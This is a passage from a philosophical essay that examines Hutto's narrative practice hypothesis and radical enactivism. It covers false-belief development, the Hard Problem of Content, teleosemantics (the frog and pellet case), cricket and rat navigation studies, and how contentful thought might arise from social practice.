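Jacob agrees with most of this but mentions a possible exception. Atsushi Senju and colleagues found that people with Asperger syndrome could answer spoken questions about false beliefs but did not look ahead to where a mistaken person was about to go. Jacob suggests that language may have helped them learn to metarepresent. Sperber replies that they may have had the ability all along and used it less often or less reliably. The finding fits either explanation.

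A better reply to Sperber is that children acquire the ability in pieces. Jurgens describes one such account, by the philosopher Marco Fenici. One piece is knowing when to say that someone knows something. An experimenter shows a child a toy dog in a drawer, closes the drawer, and introduces Polly, who has never looked inside. The child can say that Polly doesn't know what is in there simply because Polly wasn't involved when the drawer was open.

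A child also needs to know what people will do, given what they are said to think. In one experiment, Bill is looking for his bag, which is either in the classroom or on the playground. The child guesses the playground, and the experimenter says that Bill thinks it is in the classroom. The child can predict that Bill will look in the classroom by treating the belief as though Bill had just announced it.

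Children usually pass both of these tests before they pass false-belief tasks. To answer correctly about Maxi, they have to connect the two pieces, because what Maxi saw determines what he thinks, which helps determine where he looks. Fenici believes children learn this connection by talking with carers about why people do things.

Moll, Ni and Stekeler-Weithofer (2022) argue in *Ontogenetic steps of understanding beliefs* that partial understanding may also be enough for toddlers to communicate with someone who is mistaken.

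Sperber could answer that a child who has only the pieces isn't yet representing beliefs, so she still has to make the leap when she connects them. That's fair, but the leap looks much shorter than the one from black and white to colour. A spoken sentence is a representation that a child can hear. She can find out that what somebody *said* was false, and then learn to treat what somebody *thinks* in a similar way. Nobody has shown that children do this, but it is at least a sketch of the account that Sperber says is missing.

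### What the restriction costs

Hutto assumes that children already understand belief, so he doesn't have to claim that stories teach them everything they need to follow stories. But his hypothesis then doesn't explain how children come to understand belief, which is what many psychologists most want to know.

The concept of belief must then come from somewhere other than stories, and the restricted hypothesis allows several possible sources. Even a nativist could accept the hypothesis and say that children are born with the concept and learn from stories how beliefs and desires combine to form reasons. Hutto himself says the concept comes from conversation, so he still has to answer Sperber's objection and the argument about learning from speakers.

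The restriction is also hard for Hutto to maintain, because his folk psychological narratives include casual conversations about why people do things. If children come to understand belief through these conversations, they are learning from narratives something he said he was taking for granted. He could avoid the difficulty by distinguishing conversations that report what people think from conversations that explain what they do, but real conversations often do both.

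### The first storytellers

A child can learn from adults who learned from their own parents, but somebody must have told the first story about a person's reasons without having heard one. Hutto argues in his 2008 book that folk psychology has a social and cultural basis rather than a biological one, so he can't say that the first storytellers inherited it.

He answers by adapting a story by the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. Sellars imagined ancestors who could talk about things and behaviour but not about inner thoughts. In the story, a genius called Jones then suggests that people who act intelligently in silence are doing something inside themselves that resembles speaking.

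In Hutto's version, people begin by describing aloud how they planned their actions. A hunter might tell the others that he wanted meat and thought the deer would come to the lake at dusk, so he waited there. Jones is now an attentive listener rather than a genius. After hearing many of these accounts, and ideally discussing them, he picks up the pattern and uses it to understand other people.

The first storytellers in Hutto's myth describe their own reasons, so they don't need to work out anyone else's. But a hunter who can say what he wanted and thought already seems to understand his own reasons. Hutto assumes that these people already had a complex language and could express plans based on beliefs and desires, so his myth leaves much of their understanding unexplained.

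He could make do with less. The hunter might have reasoned aloud only about the world: "We need meat. The deer come to the lake at dusk. Let's wait there." These sentences express a desire and a belief without mentioning either. People would not need to talk about what they had *thought* until a plan failed, for instance because the deer had gone elsewhere.

Hutto calls his account a myth and makes no claim about exactly how the practice began, but he thinks it probably began late in prehistory. He quotes the psychologist Katherine Nelson's suggestion that symbolic language, with storytelling as its central function, emerged about 35,000 years ago. He doubts the usual alternative, that our ancestors evolved folk psychology as a quick way to predict one another. He thinks guesses about other people's reasons are too unreliable for that, and that early humans could coordinate without them.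 But even an unreliable ability can be an advantage if competitors have nothing better.

The late date creates another difficulty. Archaeologists generally think people had reached Australia by about 50,000 years ago. If the practice arose only once, 35,000 years ago, it is unclear how it could have spread to people already living so far apart. Strickland and Jacob say there is no evidence of any culture whose healthy adults can't attribute beliefs, desires and intentions. Hutto could allow for an earlier origin or several separate ones, since his account of how children learn doesn't depend on the date.

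### Narrative before language

Children would find it easier to follow their first stories if they already knew from their own lives how stories are structured. Paolucci (2019), in *Social cognition, mindreading and narratives*, proposes that narrative form exists before language. He criticizes Hutto's minimal definition of a narrative for leaving out what kind of link connects the events.

Claudio Paolucci fills this gap with four steps that Algirdas Greimas, a theorist of signs and meaning, found in stories of all kinds:

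| Step | In a fairy tale | When a baby wants a toy |
|---|---|---|
| Contract: something becomes worth acting for | A king asks a hero to rescue a princess | The toy is worth having |
| Competence: the agent gains the means | The hero finds a magic sword | The baby learns that crying brings her mother |
| Performance: the agent acts | He frees the princess | She pretends to cry |
| Sanction: others respond to the result | The king rewards him | Her mother smiles and gives her the toy |

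Paolucci dates this full pattern to about nine months, and sees a simpler form in younger babies who respond to their mothers and get a smile in return. He also finds the pattern in young animals that are learning to get food. He connects pretend crying with understanding false belief, because a baby who pretends to cry is learning that other people can believe something that isn't true.

Paolucci rejects Hutto's view that belief depends on language. He follows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who identified a belief with a habit of acting in certain ways. On this view, infants and apes can have beliefs, and even some understanding of other people's beliefs, without language. Paolucci uses this to answer Jacob's 2011 objection that understanding stories might explain how four-year-olds pass spoken tests, but not how infants seem to respond to false beliefs.

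The proposal would help explain why a child who understands only goals and emotions enjoys "Little Red Riding Hood". She knows what it is to want something, try to get it, and succeed or fail. But a baby can go through the four steps without recognising them, just as she can digest milk without knowing what digestion is. To follow a story, a child has to recognise the steps in what somebody else does.

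Paolucci also applies "narrative" very widely, finding the same steps in cooking recipes and university exams. If nearly all purposeful activity has narrative form, saying that babies' activity has it too adds little to what interaction theorists already say about babies. It also doesn't explain how a child learns to fit a belief and a desire together. According to Paolucci, Gallagher and Hutto distinguish narratives from actions partly to avoid finding narratives everywhere.

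### Do the rival theories face a regress?

Hutto responds to his critics by charging that theory theory and simulation theory take for granted the principles they should explain. The charge is not quite fair to theory theorists, because Fodor and Gopnik both explain where the principles come from, even if their explanations are wrong.

Jurgens makes a more specific charge, based on an argument that Gilbert Ryle published in 1949. Ryle denied that a skill consists in knowing rules. A cook who follows a recipe also has to know how to apply it, for example when to stop stirring. If applying the recipe takes another rule, she needs a further rule for applying that one, and so on without end.

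Jurgens uses this argument against Evan Westra and Peter Carruthers, who think children have a theory of mind from birth but misunderstand the false-belief question until they learn that people talk about beliefs. Jurgens asks how children know when to apply their theory, since using a further rule to decide would start Ryle's regress.

The philosopher Jason Stanley has proposed that the regress stops because an automatic mechanism applies the knowledge without consulting any rule. Jurgens replies, following Ellen Fridland, that this works only if the mechanism doesn't respond to what a person learns. But children get better at applying what they know about minds, so their mechanism must respond to learning.

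Jurgens makes a similar objection to Fenici's account. A child who has learned rules about when people count as knowing something and what they do given their beliefs must still tell which rule matters in a new situation. Jurgens thinks Fenici can't explain how the child does this without adding more rules or relying on a mechanism that is already intelligent.

Jurgens's argument assumes that a mechanism which learns from experience can't stop the regress. The connectionist networks that Hutto cites are a counterexample, because they change with experience and don't use rules about how to apply what they have learned. If a child's brain can apply a template from stories this way, it could apply the principles of a theory this way too. Jurgens prefers an account in which a child's attention shifts with the story from one character's perspective to another's. But her brain would still have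 to pick out what matters in a new situation. If Jurgens accepts that it can do this without rules, he should also accept that it can apply a theory without them.

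## Why do radical enactivists say that basic minds have no content?

A brain might pick out what matters in a new situation by representing the situation as being a certain way, even if it follows no rules. In *Radicalizing enactivism*, Hutto and Myin (2013) say they think that basic cognition, such as a baby's reach for a cup or a frog's snap at a fly, does not involve representing the situation in this way. They accept that babies and frogs are sensitive to how things around them covary, but deny that this sensitivity amounts to content.

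Their main argument, the Hard Problem of Content, goes roughly like this:

1. A state has content only if it represents the world as being a certain way, so that it can be true or false, or at least accurate or inaccurate.
2. A natural explanation of content must start from things that science recognises and that don't already have content.
3. For basic minds, the best candidates are covariation, structural similarity and biological function.
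4. None of these, alone or combined, gives a state content.
5. So no existing theory explains in natural terms how basic minds could have content.

Step 5 is about theories. To reach a conclusion about minds, Hutto and Myin add that science can fully explain basic cognition without appealing to content, so there is no reason to think basic cognition has any. Their critics mostly attack step 4 or this added claim.

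### Tree rings and covariation

Hutto and Myin define information as covariation. One fact carries information about another if the two occur together by law, or reliably enough. Many trees add one ring a year, so the number of rings carries information about their age.

Fred Dretske gave a stricter definition in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* when

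P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, and P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1,

where *k* is what the receiver already knows. The signal has to make it certain that *s* is *F*, and the receiver's earlier knowledge must not have done so already. Suppose a forester knows only that a tree is between 50 and 100 years old. If trees of this kind never skip or double a ring, counting 80 rings makes it certain that the tree is 80. If they occasionally do, the probability falls below 1. The ring count then no longer carries that information by Dretske's definition, although it still does by Hutto and Myin's.

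Neither definition allows the rings to be wrong. Under Dretske's definition, rings can't carry the information that a tree is 80 years old unless it is. The looser definition allows for an 80-year-old tree with 81 rings, if a drought interrupted its growth one summer. A forester who concludes that the tree is 81 is mistaken, but the rings aren't wrong, because trees grow this way in such weather and nothing required this one to have one ring for each year.

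Marcin Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, points out another difference between covariation and representation. Covariation runs both ways, so a tree's age covaries with its rings just as its rings covary with its age, but nobody thinks the age represents the rings. Miłkowski agrees with Hutto and Myin that covariation isn't content, but objects that hardly any theorist of content still thinks it is. He believes philosophers solved the Hard Problem decades ago.

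### The frog and the pellet

Biological functions look more promising, because things with functions can go wrong. A heart that stops pumping still obeys the laws of physics, but it fails to do what hearts evolved to do. Teleosemantics is the attempt to explain content through such functions, and the philosopher Ruth Millikan developed its best-known version from 1984 onwards.

Having a function isn't enough for having content, since hearts have a function but don't represent anything. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, explain that Millikan also requires a sender and a receiver that evolved together, with a signal passing between them. For example, a honeybee that has found food dances in the hive, and other bees fly where the dance directs them. Both the dancing and the following evolved because they led bees to food. On Millikan's theory, the content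 of the dance is whatever must be true for the followers to succeed in the usual way, namely that there is food in a certain place. The dance is false if there is no food there.

A frog's eye sends a signal to the system that controls its tongue. Frogs snap at flies, but also at small dark pellets that an experimenter moves past them. If the signal meant whatever it covaries with, it would mean "fly or pellet", and a frog that swallowed a pellet would have made no mistake. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Teleosemantics seems to solve it. Frogs evolved to snap because snapping caught flies, not pellets, so on this account the signal means "fly" and is false when a pellet triggers it.

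However, there is more than one way to describe what the frog's ancestors caught. Nearly every small dark moving thing near them was a fly, and nearly every fly was food. The descriptions give different verdicts in unusual cases:

| Proposed content of the signal | A fly passes | A pellet passes | A poisonous fly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a fly | True | False | True |
| There is a small dark moving thing | True | True | True |
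| There is food | True | False | False |

Natural selection would have favoured the same frogs whichever description we choose. Hutto and Myin take this argument from Fodor and conclude that evolutionary history can't settle how the frog represents its target. Alva Noë, who criticises them on other grounds, makes a similar point in *The enactive approach* (2021). If meat was part of an animal's evolutionary past, so was unspoiled meat, and so perhaps was anything the animal can't tell apart from meat.

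Teleosemanticists disagree about what the frog's signal represents. Millikan thinks it is about food, because only food kept the frog's ancestors alive. Karen Neander thought it was about something small, dark and moving, because that is what the frog's visual system detects. One of them may be right, but each had to add a principle about which part of the evolutionary history matters.

### Truth without a point of view

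Mann and Pain think Hutto and Myin conflate two requirements for content. The first is that a state with content can be true or false. The second, which philosophers call intensionality, is that the state presents its object in a particular way. For example, "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but someone can believe that the morning star is a planet without believing that the evening star is one.

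They argue that Millikan's signals meet the demand for truth. They concede that adding a function to an ordinary correlation might not be enough, and that some versions of teleosemantics do little more than that. But a bee's dance differs from tree rings, which have no receiver. The dance corresponds to food only because dancers and followers evolved together. When a shadow triggers the frog's signal, the signal is false, which explains why the frog gets nothing to eat.

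Mann and Pain also discuss signals that are right by accident. A nerve in the frog's eye might misfire just as a fly passes. The sender has malfunctioned, but the signal is correct and the frog gets its meal. This is a good reply to anyone who says that functions distinguish only between working and not working, because it shows that whether a signal is correct is a different question from whether its sender is working.

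They say that teleosemantics doesn't have to provide intensionality. Philosophers mainly want intensionality to explain puzzles like the one about Venus, and Millikan explains these in another way.

They seem right that a state could be true or false without presenting its object in a particular way, but this doesn't remove the difficulty about the frog. The three descriptions in the table disagree about when the signal is true, not just about how it presents the fly, so Mann and Pain still need Millikan's reason for choosing food.

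The philosopher John Haugeland raised a further objection. He imagined a species of bird that avoids yellow butterflies because many of them are poisonous. Because of a quirk in their eyes, the birds also avoid a harmless butterfly with red and green stripes. Haugeland denied that the birds mistake the stripes for yellow, because every healthy bird of the species responds this way. He thought that by biological standards one bird can be abnormal, but the whole species can't be wrong. A follower of Millikan could answer that the signal means "poisonous" rather than "yellow". The signal would then be false in every bird that responds to the striped butterfly, so a whole species could be wrong.

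### Directedness without description

Hutto and Myin keep most of Millikan's account but drop its appeal to content. They call their version "teleosemiotics", although the review of *Evolving Enactivism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews credits the idea to Peter Godfrey-Smith, who proposed it in 2006 without using the name. On this view, the frog's snap is aimed at flies because of the species' history, and it misses its target when it hits a pellet. But nothing in the frog represents the target as a fly, as food or as a small dark thing. Hutto and Myin call this kind of directedness "Ur-intentionality", and they think much of human cognition has it too.

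On the ur-intentionality account, the frog's signal is not true or false under any row of the table, so there is no need to choose between the rows. This is an advantage over teleosemantics, but Hutto and Myin still have to choose a description of what the frog's ancestors caught in order to say that *flies* are the target. Their description can be vaguer than Millikan's because it doesn't have to fix exactly when a signal is true.

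In *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin give two reasons for denying that the frog's mind has content, rather than keeping Millikan's theory and admitting that the content is vague. First, what such creatures do can be explained without content. Second, content needs a kind of standard that biology doesn't supply. They quote the philosopher Huw Price, who says that language users "bind themselves, in principle, to standards beyond themselves". A child who says "fly" can accept that it was a pellet and take the word back, whereas a frog that spits the pellet out hasn't accepted a standard that it then failed to meet. Hutto and Myin think that content arises with practices like the child's.

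Mann and Pain worry that the remaining disagreement may be merely verbal. Both sides agree about the frog's eye, its tongue, how the two evolved and when snapping fails. Millikan calls the signal false, while Hutto and Myin say the response missed its target. Hutto's *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity*, from 1998, adds to this suspicion because it defends a "modest biosemantic theory" on which simple states have content but not truth conditions. That sounds a lot like what he now describes as directedness without content.

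### How a cricket finds a mate

Whether the word "content" matters depends partly on whether it helps explain anything. Female crickets provide a fairly simple test. A male sings by rubbing his wings together, and a female walks to him in the dark. In the 1990s Barbara Webb built robots that found a loudspeaker playing the song without separate steps for recognising the song, locating its source and steering towards it, though the task seems to require them.

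A cricket's ears are on its front legs, and a tube of air connects them. Sound reaches each eardrum directly from outside and, slightly later, through the tube. At the pitch of the male's song, the two combine so that the eardrum nearer to him vibrates more. In Webb's robot, each ear drives one artificial neuron. The neuron on the louder side fires first, and the robot turns to that side. The turn changes the position of the ears, so the next pulse of song may reach them differently and cause another turn. After enough turns, the robot reaches the loudspeaker playing the song.

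The same mechanism makes the robot selective about which songs it follows. Its neurons need a short silence between pulses to recover, or neither will clearly fire first. If the pulses come too slowly, the robot doesn't turn often enough to stay on course. It therefore follows only songs with roughly the right rhythm, although it has no separate part for identifying them.

A contentless explanation mentions the ears, the tube, the neurons, and the way each turn affects the next sound. For a real cricket, it can add that this way of steering evolved because it led females to mates. A representational explanation adds that the left neuron firing first represents that a male is on the left. This makes the mechanism easier to follow and gives a simple reason to call walking to a loudspeaker a mistake, but it doesn't predict any different turns. The evolutionary history also explains the mistake,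 because the mechanism evolved to lead females to males and a loudspeaker isn't one. For this robot, then, Hutto and Myin seem to be right that talk of content adds little.

Real crickets are more complicated. In 2005 James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig placed females on a ball that recorded their steering. The females turned slightly towards any pattern of sound. After hearing male song for two to five seconds, they turned much more strongly, even towards unattractive sounds mixed in with it. So recognition does seem to be a separate process in crickets, and its effect lasts beyond a single pulse.

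A representationalist could say that this lasting state represents that a male is nearby. An enactivist could say that the song strengthens the steering. The second description covers everything Poulet and Hedwig observed. But their result also gives a reason not to assume that an animal works like a robot just because the two behave similarly.

### Learning and several senses

Mohan Matthen thinks such examples are far too simple to support conclusions about minds in general. In his *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism*, he examines a robot by Rodney Brooks that wanders without hitting things. Once a second, its sonar produces a map of distances and directions. One process stops the robot if something is straight ahead. Another uses the map to compute a force that pushes the robot away from obstacles. Brooks insisted that the processes only pass numbers to each other.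 Matthen replies that you can't understand why the robot has these processes unless you know that the numbers concern the location of obstacles.

Hutto and Myin could answer that this shows what an engineer needs to know, not what the robot represents. That answer is less convincing here than for the cricket robot, because Brooks's machine computes its next move from a map. If the sonar falsely registers a wall, it is natural to explain the robot's swerve by saying that the map was wrong. The case matters because Hutto and Myin write that if even these robots need content, their view is "false across the board".

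Matthen's other examples concern learning. The sea hare, a marine slug with about 20,000 neurons, can learn to withdraw its gill in response to a signal it previously ignored. Matthen regards this change as a stored representation of a regularity in the environment, since it persists when the animal isn't interacting with anything relevant. But a footpath across a field also preserves a record of where people have walked without representing their routes. An enactivist can say that the slug, too, has only changed how it responds.

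The dog who expects dinner at five is a better example. If no food appears, she sits by her bowl, bothers her owner, whines and slobbers. One thing she has learned affects all these responses. This is much harder to describe as a change in a single habit, and Hutto and Myin would have to explain how so many responses could change together without a state that represents when dinner comes.

Matthen also cites a study by Marc Ernst and Martin Banks, in which people judged an object by sight and touch together. When the view got worse, they relied more on touch. Matthen argues that the brain must therefore represent how reliable each sense is. The brain does have to adjust to their reliability, but thermostats and other devices adjust to things without obviously representing them, so Matthen needs a further argument.

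Matthen responds directly to step 4 with his own account of content. He agrees that covariation isn't enough, but thinks content comes from how a whole system uses states that covary with things. If Sally believes that it is raining, and that the match is off if it is raining, she will tend to believe that the match is off. Her beliefs have content because they affect one another in ways that suit the information they carry. Matthen thinks the visual system works similarly, for example when a brain area responds to two circles, a line and an oval only if they are arranged like a face.

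This adds how the system is organised, which the list in step 3 leaves out. It isn't clear, though, that the face example shows enough organisation. A lock opens only when all its pins are in the right positions, but it doesn't infer anything from them. Matthen needs a way to distinguish drawing a conclusion from merely responding to a combination.

### Maps in the brain

Some states seem to guide animals even when the things those states concern are out of reach. Miłkowski emphasises that a brain can contain something like a model, whose parts are related to one another in the same way as things in the world. Someone with a map of a town can work out that the bridge is closer than the ferry without visiting either. Miłkowski thinks Hutto and Myin overlook how much this kind of reasoning depends on structural similarity rather than on simple covariation.

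The best evidence for such maps comes from rats. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported brain cells that fire when a rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. Researchers can decode the rat's position by recording enough of these "place cells". This alone shows only that the cells' firing covaries with the rat's position, as the number of rings in a tree covaries with its age.

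In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster reported that when rats paused before heading to a remembered feeding place, their place cells often fired in a rapid sequence. The researchers decoded the sequence as a path to that place, and the path resembled the route the rat then took. The rat hadn't moved yet, so the cells weren't just responding to where it was.

Hutto and Myin give a general reply to arguments of this kind in *Evolving Enactivism*. They follow the philosopher Rosa Cao, who argues that a single neuron responds to local regularities and rewards rather than to messages about the outside world. They extend this to the whole brain and see no reason to think that any part of it sends or receives content. If they are right, decoding shows what a researcher can learn from the rat's brain, not what the brain represents to the rat. The same doubt applies to decoding beliefs from language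 models. Hutto and Myin also say that structural similarities are common in nature and can't be correct or incorrect by themselves.

These replies work against an argument from decoding alone, but less well if the rat uses the sequence to choose its route. A sequence leading to the wrong place would then explain why the rat ended up there, much as a bad map explains why a walker got lost. The results suggest that rats use the sequences, but proving it would require changing a sequence and seeing whether the rat changed its route to match.

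The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, in *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, mentions animals that hide food in thousands of places and find it again. He says the only available explanation involves representations, and that the success of simple robots doesn't show otherwise. Hutto replied online that the book argues mainly for the possibility of cognition without content, and that how far such explanations can go is a "bet" about future science. This is a modest position, so the book doesn't show that rats or food-hiding birds lack content.

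Human memory raises a similar problem. Neumann (2026), in *The hard problem of content and why we should solve it*, accepts that some robots manage without representing the world, but argues that people are different because of how human memory works. Hutto and Myin can agree that an adult's memory that her aunt wore a green coat has content, because she can also say so. Neumann's argument is a problem for them only if it extends to memories that don't depend on language.

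### Illusions and the experience of animals

Hutto and Myin also deny that perception has content in adults who can talk. Tom Roberts (2013), who finds their criticisms of other theories "largely compelling", thinks this is the weakest part of their own view. A plate seen at an angle projects an oval onto the eye, but people see that it is round. Roberts objects that if perception doesn't attribute shapes to things, it seems that only those who can talk could see a plate's real shape.

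Illusions, such as a stick that looks bent in water, are difficult for the same reason. Hutto and Myin can't say the experience is inaccurate, so they have to locate any mistake in the belief it prompts. But someone who knows about the illusion doesn't believe the stick is bent, and it still looks bent to her. They could say that she isn't making a mistake, and that the stick just affects her eyes much as a bent one would. This is consistent, but it gives up the common idea that her eyes are misleading her.

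Noë defends a less radical enactivism. He thinks animals perceive by using practical knowledge of how their movements change what they sense. Someone looking at a tomato has a sense of its hidden back because she knows how to bring it into view. Noë agrees that this doesn't require pictures or sentences in the head. But he thinks Hutto and Myin wrongly conclude from this that an animal's experience isn't *of* the world. That would follow only if experience had to be inside the head to be about anything, which enactivists usually deny. He says an animal can find out where the nuts are even without language.

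In *Re-affirming experience, presence, and the world*, Hutto and Myin reply that their view doesn't deny experience or the world. Ur-intentionality gives them some support, because it allows a squirrel's search to have nuts as its target. But they can't easily say that the squirrel has found out where the nuts are, since finding out normally means getting something right. Noë can say this, because for him practical knowledge doesn't consist in having true sentences or pictures in one's head. However, he then has to explain what makes the squirrel's knowledge correct.

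Other enactivists also want more detail. Tom Froese (2014) welcomes the attack on content but complains that Hutto and Myin never explain what an organism or an interest is, even though they say basic minds act on their interests.

### Is the standard for content too high?

Several critics think that Hutto and Myin set a standard that nothing could meet. If covariation and function can't produce content in a frog, it is hard to see how adding other people could produce it in a child. Miłkowski calls this a double standard for language and basic minds. Nikolai Alksnis (2016) notes that learning to eat with chopsticks is also a social practice and doesn't seem to create content. He thinks Hutto and Myin should have rejected content altogether. In *Evolving Enactivism*, they answer that the problem is insoluble only for people who rely on too few resources, and that they themselves can also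 draw on anthropology and developmental psychology. Heras Escribano (2025), in *Radical Enactivism and the Neo-Pragmatist Problem of the Origins of Content*, argues that they still assume the step from directedness to content without explaining it.

Piccinini objects to the standard for a different reason, saying that cognitive scientists use "representation" for the kind of state that Millikan and Dretske describe. If Hutto and Myin want to reserve the word for something closer to language, scientists can call these states "schmepresentations" and carry on as before. Hutto replied that the dispute isn't verbal, because he and Myin use "content" for anything with conditions of satisfaction, whether or not it resembles a sentence.

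This reply weakens the Hard Problem. If content needs only conditions that the world may or may not satisfy, then Mann and Pain have a good case that a bee's dance has content. Hutto and Myin's argument for step 4 is stronger if content also requires a state to present its object under a particular description. But few scientists who talk about representations in rats or frogs claim that much. Hutto and Myin would still have to dispute the weaker claim, for which teleosemantics has a reasonable defence.

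### From no theory to no content

Even if step 4 is right, the lack of a theory of content for basic minds doesn't prove that they have no content. Biologists used genes to explain inheritance for decades before anyone knew what genes were made of. Miłkowski similarly argues that scientists may use representation to explain behaviour before philosophers have explained what it is. So Hutto and Myin also need their claim that science can fully explain basic cognition without content. That looks right for Webb's robot, but nobody has yet shown it for a rat choosing a route.

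*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives perhaps the clearest current version of the sceptical case. It accepts that teleosemantics can explain *which* content a state has in an animal already organised to use content. But it argues that when the theory is used to explain how the first representations arose, its appeal to states with the right kind of use assumes that such an organisation already exists. A defender of Millikan can reply that evolution could build this organisation gradually, starting with a cell that reacts to light and makes the animal move. If so, there may never have been a first representation, just as there was no first bird.

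This sceptical argument is also weaker than Hutto and Myin's, because it leaves teleosemantics standing as an account of animals that exist now.

On the other side, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory. Shea keeps the idea that content depends on functions but allows functions to come from learning as well as evolution. A state's content depends on which of its relations to the world explains how the system succeeds at its task. For a rat that has learned where food is, the relevant relation would be between its place cells and the places in the arena. That gives the rat's error a definite description, since the sequence led to a corner with no food. The theory helps less with the frog, whose success at catching flies still fits all three descriptions.

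In a 2025 dissertation, Goncalves avoids the Hard Problem by treating content as a tool scientists use in their models, not as something brain states have in themselves. Scientists could then keep describing a rat's map as right or wrong without first explaining content in natural terms. But Hutto and Myin could accept this and still say that nothing in the rat is true or false.

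## How could minds without content come to have thoughts with content?

Hutto and Myin deny content to frogs and crickets, but not to people who can talk. If a woman says it is raining, her statement is true or false, and so is the belief it expresses. Hutto and Myin accept that they must therefore explain where content comes from, since they think nobody is born with it.

In *The Natural Origins of Content* (2015), Hutto and the philosopher Glenda Satne ask how creatures that lacked content came to have it. Most theorists have instead tried to say which natural facts content consists in, much as chemists say what water consists of. The answer to Hutto and Satne's question would be a history, which wouldn't need a formula for working out what any given state means.

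They think content arises when people take part in social practices that use shared symbols. This can look circular, because people seem to need thoughts before they can take part in anything. Hutto and Myin set out the worry as three claims:

1. Taking part in social practices requires cognition.
2. Cognition requires intentionality, or being directed at things.
3. Intentionality requires content.

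If all three claims are true, anyone who can join a social practice already has content, so content can't come from social practices. Satne (2016) raises this worry in *A Two-Step Theory of the Evolution of Human Thinking* while discussing the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who traces contentful thought to people's tendency to cooperate and learn from one another.

Hutto and Myin reject the third claim. A baby can be directed at her mother's face without representing it as being any particular way, and they think this is enough for her to start joining in. In *The Genealogy of Content or the Future of an Illusion* (2015), the philosopher Alex Rosenberg doubts that such directedness exists. He argues that it would have to allow for error without falsity, which he thinks is impossible. But a heart can fail without being false, so this part of his objection seems hasty.

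### From reaching to making claims

The account has roughly four steps, which a girl learning the word "dog" can illustrate:

| Step | What the girl does | How she can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Directedness | She reaches for the neighbour's dog | She grabs a shaggy cushion instead |
| Conformity | She says "dog" when her mother does | Her mother shakes her head |
| Public symbols | She says "dog" to get her father to bring the dog in | He brings her the toy dog |
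| Claims | She says that an animal across a field is a dog | The animal is a fox, whatever anybody says |

Evolution and learning explain the first step, because they have left babies ready to respond to some things and not others. The second step adds other people's approval and disapproval. Children copy the people around them and notice their reactions, so the girl can now go wrong by doing something others don't accept.

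At the third step, she can use a sound to get something done. The philosopher Danièle Moyal-Sharrock describes this step in more detail in *From Deed to Word*, drawing on John Canfield, who kept a diary of how his daughter learned to talk. A baby first lifts her arms because somebody is already picking her up. Later she lifts them to ask to be picked up. After hearing "up we go" many times, she says "up" instead.

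The fourth step adds a new kind of error. In a passage Rosenberg quotes, Hutto and Satne say that a claim can be "correct or incorrect according to how things are anyway", not just acceptable or unacceptable to a community.

No single science covers all four steps, so Hutto and Myin want to use several, including anthropology, developmental psychology, comparative psychology and social neuroscience. For example, developmental psychologists could study when children begin to accept correction, and anthropologists could study how groups come to share symbols.

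Hutto and Satne call this approach "relaxed naturalism". A strict naturalist accepts only what physics and the other hard sciences recognise, while a liberal naturalist also accepts things that no science studies. Relaxed naturalists keep to the sciences but draw on many of them. Philosophers help by clarifying the issues and combining the findings into a plausible sketch. So far Hutto and Myin have offered only a broad outline.

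Yaryhina (2023), in *Uncovering Double Standards*, objects that radical enactivists don't apply relaxed naturalism to basic minds, which they explain with natural science alone, as a strict naturalist would. They can answer that anthropology doesn't apply to bacteria, which have no culture. But relaxed naturalism also draws on comparative psychology, and comparative psychologists often describe animals as representing where food is. If relaxed naturalists take these descriptions literally, they must accept that some animals have content without language. If they don't, they need to explain why they reinterpret this science and not the others.

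### When does "dog" become true or false?

Suppose the girl points at a cat and says "dog", and her mother says, "No, that's a cat." By the standards of English, the girl has said something false. But those standards existed before she was born, and a parrot that squawks "dog" at a cat breaks them too, though few people would say the parrot has a false belief.

The girl may stop calling cats "dogs" only because her mother shakes her head. If her mother smiled at the mistake instead, a girl who cared only about her mother's reaction would have no reason to stop. Asking for the dog doesn't give her a truth condition either, because a request is neither true nor false, whether or not her father brings the dog in.

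Now she and her brother see an animal across a field. She says it is a dog and he says it is a fox. They walk closer, she sees that it is a fox, and she takes back what she said without anyone having to frown at her. Even if her brother had also called it a dog, they could both have walked closer and admitted they were wrong.

By this point it makes sense to give her claim a truth condition: "That's a dog" is true if and only if the animal is a dog. Her claim would have been false even if her brother had agreed with it. She needn't reach this point at an exact moment. A younger child who looks at her mother's face and then back at the animal may be partway there.

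Von Heiseler (2020) gives disagreement a larger role, arguing that the division of statements into true and false comes from disputes between speakers with conflicting interests, not from animals' minds or their surroundings. If so, the brother matters because children would learn to check what they say by having to defend it.

The girl has an advantage over the first speakers because her mother already speaks a language in which "dog" means dog. The first speakers had to get from calls and requests to claims without being corrected by anyone who already knew the difference. So the account is better at explaining how a child could join the practice of making claims than at explaining how the practice began.

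In *Content, Control and Display* (2015), Kim Sterelny suggests instead that our ancestors first developed much more complex ways of using representations to control behaviour, and that practices of interpreting one another grew out of these. The first speakers would then already have had many thoughts to express. But this account requires content before language, so Sterelny has to solve the Hard Problem of Content for minds without language, which Hutto and Myin think nobody can do.

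### Where stories fit in

Hutto's narrative practice hypothesis takes up the child's development after this point, because it assumes that she can already represent what people believe.

The girl in the field can soon say, "He thinks it's a dog, but it's a fox." She can then follow a story about a farmer who opens his gate because he thinks the fox is his dog and wants to let it in. The story gives her practice in fitting the belief and the desire together. But she already needed thoughts that can be true or false to understand the farmer's mistake, so her first such thoughts didn't come from the story.

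Fiction complicates this order slightly. To follow "Little Red Riding Hood", a child has to understand sentences about the wolf without taking them as claims to be checked against the world. Hutto could say that children learn to make claims first and then learn when not to check them. However, many children start to pretend in their second year, when they can say very little.

### Pretend play before social practices

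A child crawls under the kitchen table and growls, pretending to be a lion in a cave. Martin Weichold and Zuzanna Rucińska think she can do this only by interpreting the table as a cave. Hutto replied that people can pretend with "the most minimal script-like knowledge" and no interpretation, and that the table is present throughout.

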